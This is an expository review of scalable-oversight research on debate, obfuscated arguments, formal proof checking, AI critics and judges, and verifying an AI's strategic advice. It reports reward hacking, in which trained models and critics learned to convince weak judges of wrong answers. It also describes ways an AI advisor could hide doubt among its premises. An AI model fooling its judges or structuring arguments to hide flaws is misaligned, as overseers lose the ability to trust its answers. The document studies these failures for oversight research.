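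In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles, using questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice had to argue that a given answer was correct. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and two larger commercial models acted as the judge.

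The training ran for up to 100 iterations. Each iteration updated Bob to bring his probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and every fifth iteration also updated Alice to increase her reward. This roughly follows the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to train Bob more often than Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her current strategy.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without a clear upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour stayed close to the untrained model's. Runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models did no better, although the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations.

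A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run suggests why. Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%, even though he had the passage in front of him.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are structural, caused by a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn rather than by the small scale. Their results don't support such a strong conclusion. They write in the abstract that the debaters converged to degenerate strategies, but Alice hardly changed during training and so hadn't converged to anything. They themselves list model size and limited computing power among the likely reasons for the lack of learning.

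The setup also differed from the protocol. Bob learned from the larger models' verdicts on the subclaims, whereas the protocol consults the judge only at a leaf. The trees were shallow, and no argument was designed to hide a flaw. The experiment therefore shows that very small models had trouble taking part in this kind of debate at all, but it provides almost no evidence about obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou published it in June 2026, a month before the corrected theorem. They propose that later work should make sure the judge's verdicts, the subclaims and Bob's probabilities are sound before trying deep trees with hidden flaws.

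## Writing out the whole argument and checking every step

Prover-estimator debate rejects long arguments that fail if any single step is false, but a critic who can read every step can check them. In the coin argument, for example, a critic who may lift all 1,023 cups will find the false leaf. An author can hide a flaw only if the argument is too long for the critic to go through, so one way to avoid the problem is to accept only arguments that the author has written out in full.

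### One transcript and one disputed step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, turn this idea into a procedure. In their example, a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to collect the published studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically. The debate then has three moves:

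1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including what she expects a human expert to say about each study.
2. Bob reads the transcript and points to a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge rules on that step alone. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice dropped a good study because it spoiled her result, Bob can point to that decision, and the judge has to read only that study. Bob can find the bad decision because he can redo every step. The theory assumes that both debaters can accurately predict how a person would rule on any single step.

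If the plan takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge rules on a fixed number of steps, however large T is, so each debate during training needs little human judgement. After training, the developers ask for no human rulings and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

The procedure takes more work when people disagree about the steps. Alice must then give probabilities, such as a 75% chance that an expert would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of experts. Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long transcript, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a number K. If every probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion may be off by at most K × δ.

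An average over a population has a small K, because a few wrong answers barely move it. If the question is whether an odd number of people answered "yes", K can be as large as the population, because one changed answer reverses the result. The number of human rulings grows with K², so the procedure saves work only when K is well below the square root of T. A chain of T steps that must all hold can have a K of T. Long arguments that fail if any step is wrong therefore need many human rulings under this procedure too, unless people agree about the steps.

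The fixed number of rulings can also be large. For K = 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect about 20 million sample verdicts on the disputed step. That number comes from a proof, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer.

### What the full transcript costs

Alice has to write the transcript in steps that people can judge, and writing it may take far more work than finding the answer did. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned shortcuts from its training data. The model may answer a question almost immediately, but justifying the shortcuts to a person might take about as many steps as there are items in the data.

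Recursive debate was supposed to avoid writing out the whole argument. Suppose Alice reaches her answer in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. The full transcript would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes down her 1,000 steps, Bob points out the one that is wrong, and she writes out only the 1,000 smaller steps below it. That makes 2,000 steps instead of a million, and with a third level it would be 3,000 instead of a billion.

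An obfuscated argument cancels the saving. If Bob doesn't know which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, Alice has to expand all of them, which brings the total back to a million steps. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by having Alice write out all million steps from the start.

Barnes and Christiano point out that debaters hardly need a complicated debate if both sides can write out their entire arguments and have every step checked. A model trained to imitate a human judge could read the arguments for flaws, though how often such models make mistakes is a question for experiments. The arguments could be much too long for an unaided person to check, provided they were small compared with the computation used in training.

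### The class MA

Complexity theorists describe this kind of checking with a story about Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is powerful but untrustworthy, and hands Arthur a written argument w. Arthur is an ordinary computer that can toss coins, and he has to check w in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class MA if Arthur has a way of checking such that:

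- when the answer is "yes", there is some w that he accepts with a probability above 2/3;
- when the answer is "no", he accepts any w with a probability below 1/3.

If Arthur repeats the check 101 times and takes the majority result, the chance of a wrong verdict is below one in a thousand. Without the coin tosses, the class would be NP.

Barnes and Christiano write that if the debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions in MA. To see why, suppose a debate procedure works when both debaters are ordinary computers and Alice may start with an argument w that was hard to find. Arthur could take w, run copies of Alice and Bob himself, and see who wins. He can therefore settle any question the debate can settle by checking a written argument instead. If the debate needs human rulings, Arthur must be able to ask for them too, but the reasoning is the same.

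The hope in 2018 was that debate could settle questions in PSPACE, a class that includes questions such as whether a move wins in a board game. A full argument that the move wins has to answer every possible reply, then every reply to that answer, and so on. With 100 possible replies at each of ten turns, there are 100^10, or 10^20, lines of play. Two perfect players could settle the question by playing out one of these lines. Ordinary debaters don't know the perfect moves and can't write out all 10^20 lines. A debater may have an excellent instinct for the right move, but the judge can't confirm it.

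### The Kepler conjecture

People may be unable to verify an argument even when its author has written it out in full. In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he had completed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

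The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it because they had been unable to check all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy for the problem. The journal published the written part in 2005.

The referees were like a judge who has checked many leaves and found them all true. Their 99% figure was an overall impression that would have been good enough for most decisions. But it couldn't rule out a single bad calculation, which might have been enough to break the proof.

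Hales responded by starting a project to rewrite the proof for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. A small part of the program, called the kernel, does the checking. The result doesn't depend on who wrote a step or why, so the reader doesn't have to trust the author. The kernel can also check every step rather than just a sample.

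Writing the proof in this form was the hard part. Hales and about twenty collaborators finished in August 2014, more than eleven years after the project began. They found mistakes in the original text, but none that overturned the result.

AI systems have since made this work much faster. Scientific American reports that the company Math, Inc. gave its system Gauss nothing but a paper on the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. Gauss turned the paper into about 120,000 lines of code for Lean, a widely used proof assistant.

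### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

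Nobody had checked all of this at once. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one case depended on a manuscript that its author never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result has about 43.1 million lines of Lean, or almost 2,900 for every page of the original.

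The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. But in 34 places, Axiom had to depart from the published record in a way it considered noteworthy. The most serious case concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

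So mathematicians relied for decades on a written argument whose false steps its readers hadn't found, and they were still right about the conclusion. A false step shows that an argument fails as written, but the author may be able to repair it, and group theorists had good reasons to believe the classification apart from the details of each page. This is somewhat reassuring for people who rely on long arguments by honest experts, but much less so when the argument is the only reason to believe the conclusion, as may happen when an AI system answers a question that nobody else has studied.

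### A few random checks

If an argument is fully formal, a checker doesn't have to read all of it. The author can re-encode the proof so that any flaw shows up in many places, and a few random checks will probably catch it. Computer scientists call the result a probabilistically checkable proof.

The encoding relies on a property of polynomials. Suppose two people each have a list of 1,000 numbers, and the lists differ in one place. If they compare one randomly chosen entry, they have a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing. Now let each of them use the list as the coefficients of a polynomial,

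c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c₉₉₉x⁹⁹⁹,

and work out its value at a million points. (They calculate with remainders after division by a prime slightly above a million, so that the numbers stay small.) Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 999 points. If the two people compare their values at one random point, they will now notice the difference with a probability of at least 99.9%.

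To treat a proof this way, the author turns logic into arithmetic. "True" becomes 1, "false" becomes 0, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas also work for numbers other than 0 and 1, such as 7, so the author can extend the whole proof to a much larger set of points. A single bad step then makes the equations fail at most of those points. Further tests catch an author who writes down an improper encoding. For problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, the checker can get useful evidence from just three randomly chosen bits of the encoded solution, however long it is, and can repeat the test to become more certain.

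This method doesn't work when people have to judge some of the steps. The encoding would need a verdict at every extra point, but an expert can only judge actual studies, and the extra points don't correspond to any. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem behind these proofs is false for computations that can consult a black box, such as human judgement.

Alice could instead write down the verdicts she expects and encode the rest of the argument around them. Random checks would then show that her conclusion follows from those verdicts, but not that the verdicts are right. If she has misjudged one study, the encoded proof would still pass the checks, because everything in it follows correctly from the wrong verdict.

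*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) combines the two kinds of checking. Alice commits to her list of verdicts with a cryptographic hash, so she can't change it later, and uses an encoded argument to prove that the list leads to her conclusion. The judge then checks a random sample of the verdicts. This method needs no second debater, but the conclusion must still hold if a small share of the verdicts are wrong. If it can tolerate 1% wrong verdicts, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching a list with more errors than that. Li and colleagues point out that this tolerance for errors is a special case of a low ρ.

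Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could meet the condition through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers but does little for a long argument whose steps must all hold. If such an argument has 1,000 steps and Alice lists five answers for each, she can still get one false step accepted by misreporting three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no procedure with a single author can work for every argument of this kind, which is consistent with the lower bound on queries described earlier.

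### What the computer leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement matches the author's claim. A 2026 post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The formal version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

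Someone would notice this mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* lists several, including a condition that nothing can satisfy. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true because no such primes exist. An author can also give a statement a misleading name. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, call it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove it.

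Checking the statement of the classification of finite simple groups is a large job in itself. Xena counts around 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the theorem says, many of them for the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those 26 carefully, and considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. But the proof isn't evidence against a definition that is too broad, because that would make the list include too much and the theorem easier to prove.

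Readers also have to look at which result the computer checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of those cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsense proof that appeared to pass because of a bug in Lean, which Lean's developers quickly fixed. The proof used a feature that depends on Lean's compiler being correct as well as its kernel, and a standard command that lists a proof's assumptions would have revealed this. Trail of Bits recommends work on independent kernels, so that a fault in one is less likely to let a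 bad proof through.

These problems are manageable in mathematics, where people can check a few thousand lines of definitions instead of millions of lines of proof. Arguments about the world also depend on facts. In the caffeine example, Lean could check every calculation from the table of exam results to the final average, but not whether the students in the caffeine group actually drank the coffee, or whether a study's flaws were bad enough to exclude it. The author has to supply such claims as assumptions, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from them. If one of 1,000 assumptions is false, the conclusion may be false even though Lean has checked every step. Someone still has to find the false assumption by examining the evidence for each.

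## How well trained AI critics and judges find flaws

Most critics of a long argument will be AI models, and so will many of the judges. Some experiments test whether a model can find the first wrong step in a written solution. Others give a weak judge a critic's comments and measure whether the verdicts, or the answers themselves, improve.

### Naming the first wrong step

The older benchmark ProcessBench asked models to find the first error in solutions to problems ranging from school to olympiad level. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a harder version of this task. They had GPT-4o write proofs for 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory, and experts marked each proof as correct or identified its first bad step. Six newer models then read each proof once and answered either "correct" or the number of the first bad step.

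| Model | Right verdict on the proof | Right verdict and right step | Flawed proofs rejected for the wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 42 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6% | 57.7% | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 78 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1% | 48.0% | 81 |

A correct proof counts the same in both percentage columns, so the difference between them gives the last column. GPT-5.4 pointed to the wrong place in 56 of the flawed proofs it rightly rejected. All six models recognized that a proof was flawed more often than they located the flaw.

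A critic facing an obfuscated argument has the same difficulty, but these figures probably overstate it. The score gives credit only for the first error, and a mistake in step 3 often makes step 5 wrong too. A critic who named step 5 could still win a debate. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests models on records of AI agents using software tools, found a similar gap. The strongest model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases, perhaps because early mistakes cause later ones. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) scores checkers on the first error so that noticing a later error doesn't count as finding its source.

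Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's scores by splitting each proof into smaller steps and translating the suspicious ones into Lean. Their system used a Lean result only if a separate check found that the formal statement meant the same as the original step. GPT-5.4 then gave the right verdict on 93.7% of the proofs and got both the verdict and the step right on 81.4%. Without the splitting, the second figure fell to 60.9%, worse than when the model simply read the proof. With a looser check on meaning, it was 70.9%.

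Asking a model to check a proof step by step can also make it less accurate. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models judge olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. One strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27 points because the model began to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working this way may miss how the rest of a proof fills an apparent gap in one step.

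They also searched for prompts that would make a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-120B, find 140 known errors. No single prompt found them all, and the strictest found 108. At least one of 12 prompts found the right error in nearly every proof, but some of these prompts rejected more than a third of the correct proofs. Several strict critics can together find almost every flaw in a proof of this length, but someone then has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

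The flaws that models produce by accident may also be easier to find than the one in the coin argument. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examined eight failed proofs by an AI model. Each proof relied on a premise it never justified, and the errors were concentrated in a few claims on which the rest depended. Eight proofs are a small sample, and a proof whose flaw the auditor couldn't find would not have counted as a failure.

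### Longer proofs

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested models on longer arguments in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They took 300 formal proofs in elementary logic, half of them more than 70 steps long, and corrupted 53, for example by reversing the conclusion of one step. The models had to classify each proof as correct or incorrect and identify the first bad line in any incorrect one.

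A checker that called every proof correct would score 82% on this test, so the results for the 53 corrupted proofs are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93% overall but only 75% on the corrupted proofs. GPT-5.2 fell from 84% to 64%, and DeepSeek Reasoner fell from 72% to 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% overall and did almost as well on the corrupted proofs.

Longer proofs were not consistently harder for the models. Nearly all the models did well on one family of problems whose proofs were among the longest. The best models did worst on a family whose proofs had up to 825 steps, but those proofs also contained enormous formulas, so length may not have been the cause. About 95% of the proofs had 150 steps or fewer, so the test provides little evidence about arguments with hundreds of thousands of leaves.

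Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models recognised mistakes they had made in the middle of a long proof when shown the bad step in isolation, which is encouraging for anyone able to check every step. They had nine leading models write their own proofs and collected 928 that contained a logical error. They took one bad step from each and asked the model that had written it whether the step's conclusion followed. The models answered no all 928 times and rated most of the questions as trivial.

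A model could therefore catch many of its own mistakes by rechecking a finished proof one step at a time. However, the researchers asked only about bad steps, so the result doesn't show how often a model would reject good ones. The steps were also pure logic, which a reader can judge without knowing anything about the world.

All of these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, and current models would probably score higher.

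### Training against a weak judge

Training tests a judge harder than a one-off test does, because the model learns from every mistake the judge makes in its favour. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, and it stayed the same throughout training. The researchers knew all the answers but used them only to measure the results.

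In the simplest version, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was right, and that verdict was the model's reward. The model's true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy rose more slowly, reached 74.7%, and stayed close to that level. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

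The gain in peak accuracy is small. It closes about 45% of the gap to training on true answers, a rough figure based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. It matters more that accuracy doesn't decline later, because on tasks without known answers, developers can't see when it starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title. The limit stopped this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained with current models and protocols will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it.

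They also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to very short replies. A critic then helped, and letting the author answer the critic helped further, though they had found no advantage in adding the author's reply with the normal judge.

Two side experiments bear more directly on checking reasoning step by step. One had no critic and required the author to present its solution as short numbered steps so the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and later fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format took up effort the model needed for the mathematics, but did not study the cause. The result at least counts against the idea that short steps are enough to make a weak judge reliable.

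In the other, they trained a critic with the true answers. It learned to say whether a solution was right fairly well, but when its task was to bring the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly and was still not very good at it. Part of the difficulty may be that the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

In a July 2026 experiment with smaller models, the judge did worse. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems. The proposed solutions became more accurate during training, and they improved more with a critic than without one. But in the longer form of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. With a stronger judge, the same decline happened more slowly, and the critic made no clear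 difference to the accuracy of the solutions.

These results come from one random seed. Kenton and colleagues also note that the debaters could already solve most of the problems when training began. Still, the July experiment shows that a debate can improve a model while making the judge's verdicts worse. An author who expects to lose most debates still does best by giving its best answer. Someone who only wants a better model might accept worse verdicts, but someone who needs a verdict on a particular answer could not rely on the judge.

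### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to study the same questions without training any models. For each of 28 problems covering programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. It then worked out which solution would win if each side could pick the best of several attempts, a method called best-of-N sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the debating, and weaker open models were the judges.

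On the programming questions, picking the solution the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critic but raised it when there was one. Letting the author reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Picking the most effective critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference.

The last result seems to conflict with the Google study, where untrained critics did no better than no critic at all, and training the critic along with the author appeared essential. Both results could be right, because during training a model can learn a way of winning that works on every question, and a fixed critic never adapts to it. Best-of-N sampling treats each question separately, so it can't show this effect. The best-of-N experiment also used only 28 questions, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit from better critiques.

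Arcadia's critics had to write without reasoning privately first. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them. They were in a similar position to a critic who suspects a flaw but hasn't located it, except that they could find the flaw if they kept going.

### Which judges a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. It compared debate, where a critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, to consultancy, where the answer's author defends it and nobody replies.

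Debate improved the verdicts in three of the five pairs, where the judge's score, the average of its performance on right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written instead of checking it.

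*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update with mathematics problems, reports improvements in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. It concludes that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. The data fit this, but eight combinations can't establish a threshold, and one of the five improvements depends on what debate is compared with. With OpenAI's open models on mathematics, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it only read the solution. Google's deliberately weakened judge also benefited from a critic, which suggests that any threshold depends on the task and on how the debate works.

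The update also shows how much the judges relied on the critic. For a Qwen judge with 35 billion parameters, one measure of how many cases it identified correctly fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues write that the judge was probably just "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. If so, the gain comes from a more accurate model's opinion, and the debate itself adds little. A reader raised the related objection that a critic who is free to agree makes this a "scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate.

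*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced competitive debate with collaboration. Two models that disagreed about an expert-level question tried to identify the point that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer. Weak judges then chose correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate, which is about the rate expected from guessing between the two answers. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, but even two honest models might be unable to find that point in an obfuscated argument.

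### The test that is still missing

None of these experiments used arguments with a flaw that neither side could find. The error-finding benchmarks contain only flaws that an expert found or a researcher planted. The debate studies used questions with known answers and scored the verdict or the final answer, so their scores can't show whether a critic lost because it couldn't find the false step. Kenton and colleagues, for example, do not know why accuracy was lower with debate than with training on true answers. Hidden flaws could be part of the reason, but the results don't establish that.

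The debates were also short. In most of them, a critic commented once on a complete solution, and perhaps the author replied. Nobody followed a dispute down an argument tree. Elasky and colleagues explicitly separate their work from the theory of obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, but the models hardly learned to take part. The closest thing to a direct test is still the human debates that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020.

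Irving's 2025 complaint that the follow-up studies were too weak to detect the problem therefore applies to the 2026 studies too. Irving was then planning datasets and human studies designed to reveal obfuscated arguments, but nothing of that kind appears to have come out since.

Researchers could directly test whether any critic or judge can tell arguments with hidden flaws from sound ones. They could plant a false step in a long argument, keep its location secret, and confirm that neither debater can find it even with plenty of time. They could then mix these arguments with sound ones of the same length and ask critics and judges to identify the flawed ones. Coin arguments would supply as many examples as needed, because only the researchers could look under the cups. For ordinary subjects, researchers would have to write long arguments with a flaw that experts miss, and make sure that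 the sound arguments really were sound.

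## What verified premises leave open in an AI's strategic recommendation

A government that asks an AI system for strategic advice has no known correct answer to check it against. Researchers can plant a false step in a proof and see who finds it, but it may take years to learn whether a country should have held out for a better treaty. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, points out that such decisions rarely have a single correct answer.

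Governments still want strategic advice from AI. The same work describes US national security agencies exploring AI that generates courses of action and advises commanders. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to affect how well states understand a changing strategic situation. Their OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, draws on interviews with senior security leaders.

In December 2025, President Trump asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, according to a Time report relayed by La Verdad's *Time revela que Trump consultó a la IA Grok* (2026). Grok replied that Maduro was an unpopular dictator and that Venezuelans might welcome his capture, according to InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026). Trump ordered the capture a few weeks later, but neither account shows that the reply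 influenced his decision. An aide could have checked the claim about Maduro's popularity against opinion polls, but the claim about Venezuelans' reaction was a forecast.

A strategic synthesis is a recommendation that combines many facts, forecasts and judgments into one course of action. Staff who can't judge it as a whole may check its premises separately instead, which is called premise-level verification. The research on obfuscated arguments helps show what these checks can achieve, but it dealt with physics questions and formal procedures. Applying it to advice for governments is an inference from the structure of the arguments, and nobody appears to have tested that inference.

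### The parts of a recommendation

In an invented example, a country buys much of its gas from a neighbour, which cuts deliveries in October and demands a higher price. The government asks an AI system what to do. The system recommends refusing to pay and living off stored gas until the neighbour gives in, and it supports this recommendation with 40 premises.

| Part | Premises | Example | What staff can check before the decision |
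|---|---|---|---|
| Reported facts | 25 | The storage sites are 88% full | Nearly everything, from meters, contracts and public records |
| Causal claims | 6 | Higher prices will make factories use a tenth less gas | What happened in similar cases |
| Forecasts of how others will respond | 6 | The neighbour will reopen talks within 60 days | How well earlier forecasts of this kind did |
| Weights given to competing aims | 2 | Not rewarding pressure matters more than a small risk of rationing | Whether the leader agrees |
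| Completeness | 1 | Nothing important is missing | Only the omissions that somebody thinks of |

Staff can partly check the causal claims. They can look up what factories did the last time gas prices rose, but that winter may have been mild, or the factories may have had a cheap substitute that no longer exists. Forecasts are harder to check, because the neighbour's leaders may not have decided what to do, and their choice will depend partly on how this government behaves.

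A records search can confirm a fact, but it can't show that the system based its recommendation on that fact. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, notes that people can check the sources a chatbot cites but have no reason to believe that its answer came from them. The storage sites may be 88% full, but the system might still have recommended holding out even if they had been half empty.

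### Forty premises

Suppose the staff confirm all 25 facts, and each of the other 15 premises looks convincing and has a 97% chance of being right. If these 15 are independent and the recommendation depends on all of them, the chance that the argument for it is sound is 0.97^15, or about 63%.

The checks were still worth doing, because if each fact had a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole case held was only about 38% before the staff started. But more work on the facts can't raise that chance above 63%, and a leader who hears that all 25 facts checked out will probably feel more confident than that.

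If the 15 premises aren't independent, the chance that all of them are true could be anywhere from 55% to 97%, and staff will rarely know where in this range it falls.

A 97% chance of being right doesn't quite fit the two weights, since a weight isn't true or false the way a meter reading is. The figure could instead be the chance that the leader would still accept the weight after thinking it over.

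Suppose instead that the staff could check any of the 40 premises but have time for only 12, because the leader wants an answer tomorrow. If exactly one premise is false and the staff choose at random, they have a 28 in 40, or 70%, chance of missing it. In practice they would start with the premises that look weakest, but that doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, where the false premise looks as good as the others.

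### The advisor writes the list

The AI system chose to present its case as 40 premises and chose which of them would be checkable facts. It could have made the same case with a very different list.

The system could report the total amount of stored gas as one premise or give a separate figure for each of ten storage sites. Ten figures give the staff more to confirm without making the case stronger. If the system had combined its 25 facts into 5, the staff would have confirmed 5 premises out of 20 instead of 25 out of 40, and the same doubt would remain.

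The system can also spread the doubt across many premises. Suppose the claim that the neighbour will give in within 60 days is 63% likely to be true. If the system presented it as a single premise, discussing it would probably take up most of the meeting. If the system splits it into 15 independent claims that are each 97% likely and must all hold, the total doubt is the same, but no single claim seems worth arguing about.

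The breakdown can also put most of the doubt in premises that staff can't check. The finance ministry can repeat a calculation showing that the neighbour will run short of money in 60 days. But any prediction about whether the neighbour's handful of leaders would rather run short than back down is a guess. The system could support the calculation with a detailed spreadsheet and mention the guess in half a sentence.

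A system may break the problem down this way without intending to deceive, because gas volumes and budgets are well documented and the thinking of foreign leaders isn't.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a case where the advisor has no such freedom. A language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser writes out every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a random check has at least a 1/J chance of catching a violation, whatever the model says. The guarantee requires a complete list and fixed records to check against. Zhang and colleagues also exclude statements without a definite truth value. The gas recommendation includes two weights that have no definite truth value, and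 nobody could list everything it must get right.

The recommendation also depends on how the question is worded. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) argues that AI increasingly shapes how leaders frame a problem before they look for answers. A leader who asks how long the country can hold out will get a different list of facts from one who asks what it would have to give up in a settlement. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that an AI system may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. Twenty-five confirmed facts would add to that authority, even if the assumption was in the question itself.

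### Flaws that lie between premises

Staff can confirm premises one at a time and still miss a flaw in how they fit together. This is a separate danger from the one discussed so far, in which nobody catches a false premise.

For example, the recommendation might count the same evidence twice. Suppose the government starts at even odds on whether the neighbour will give in. It then learns that the neighbour has a large budget gap, which is three times as likely if the neighbour is about to give in than if it isn't. That raises the chance to 75%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 90%. The system presents a ratings agency's recent downgrade of the neighbour's debt as that second piece. If the agency downgraded the debt because of the budget gap, the downgrade adds nothing and the right figure is still 75%. Both premises would still pass a check, because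 the budget gap and the downgrade are both real.

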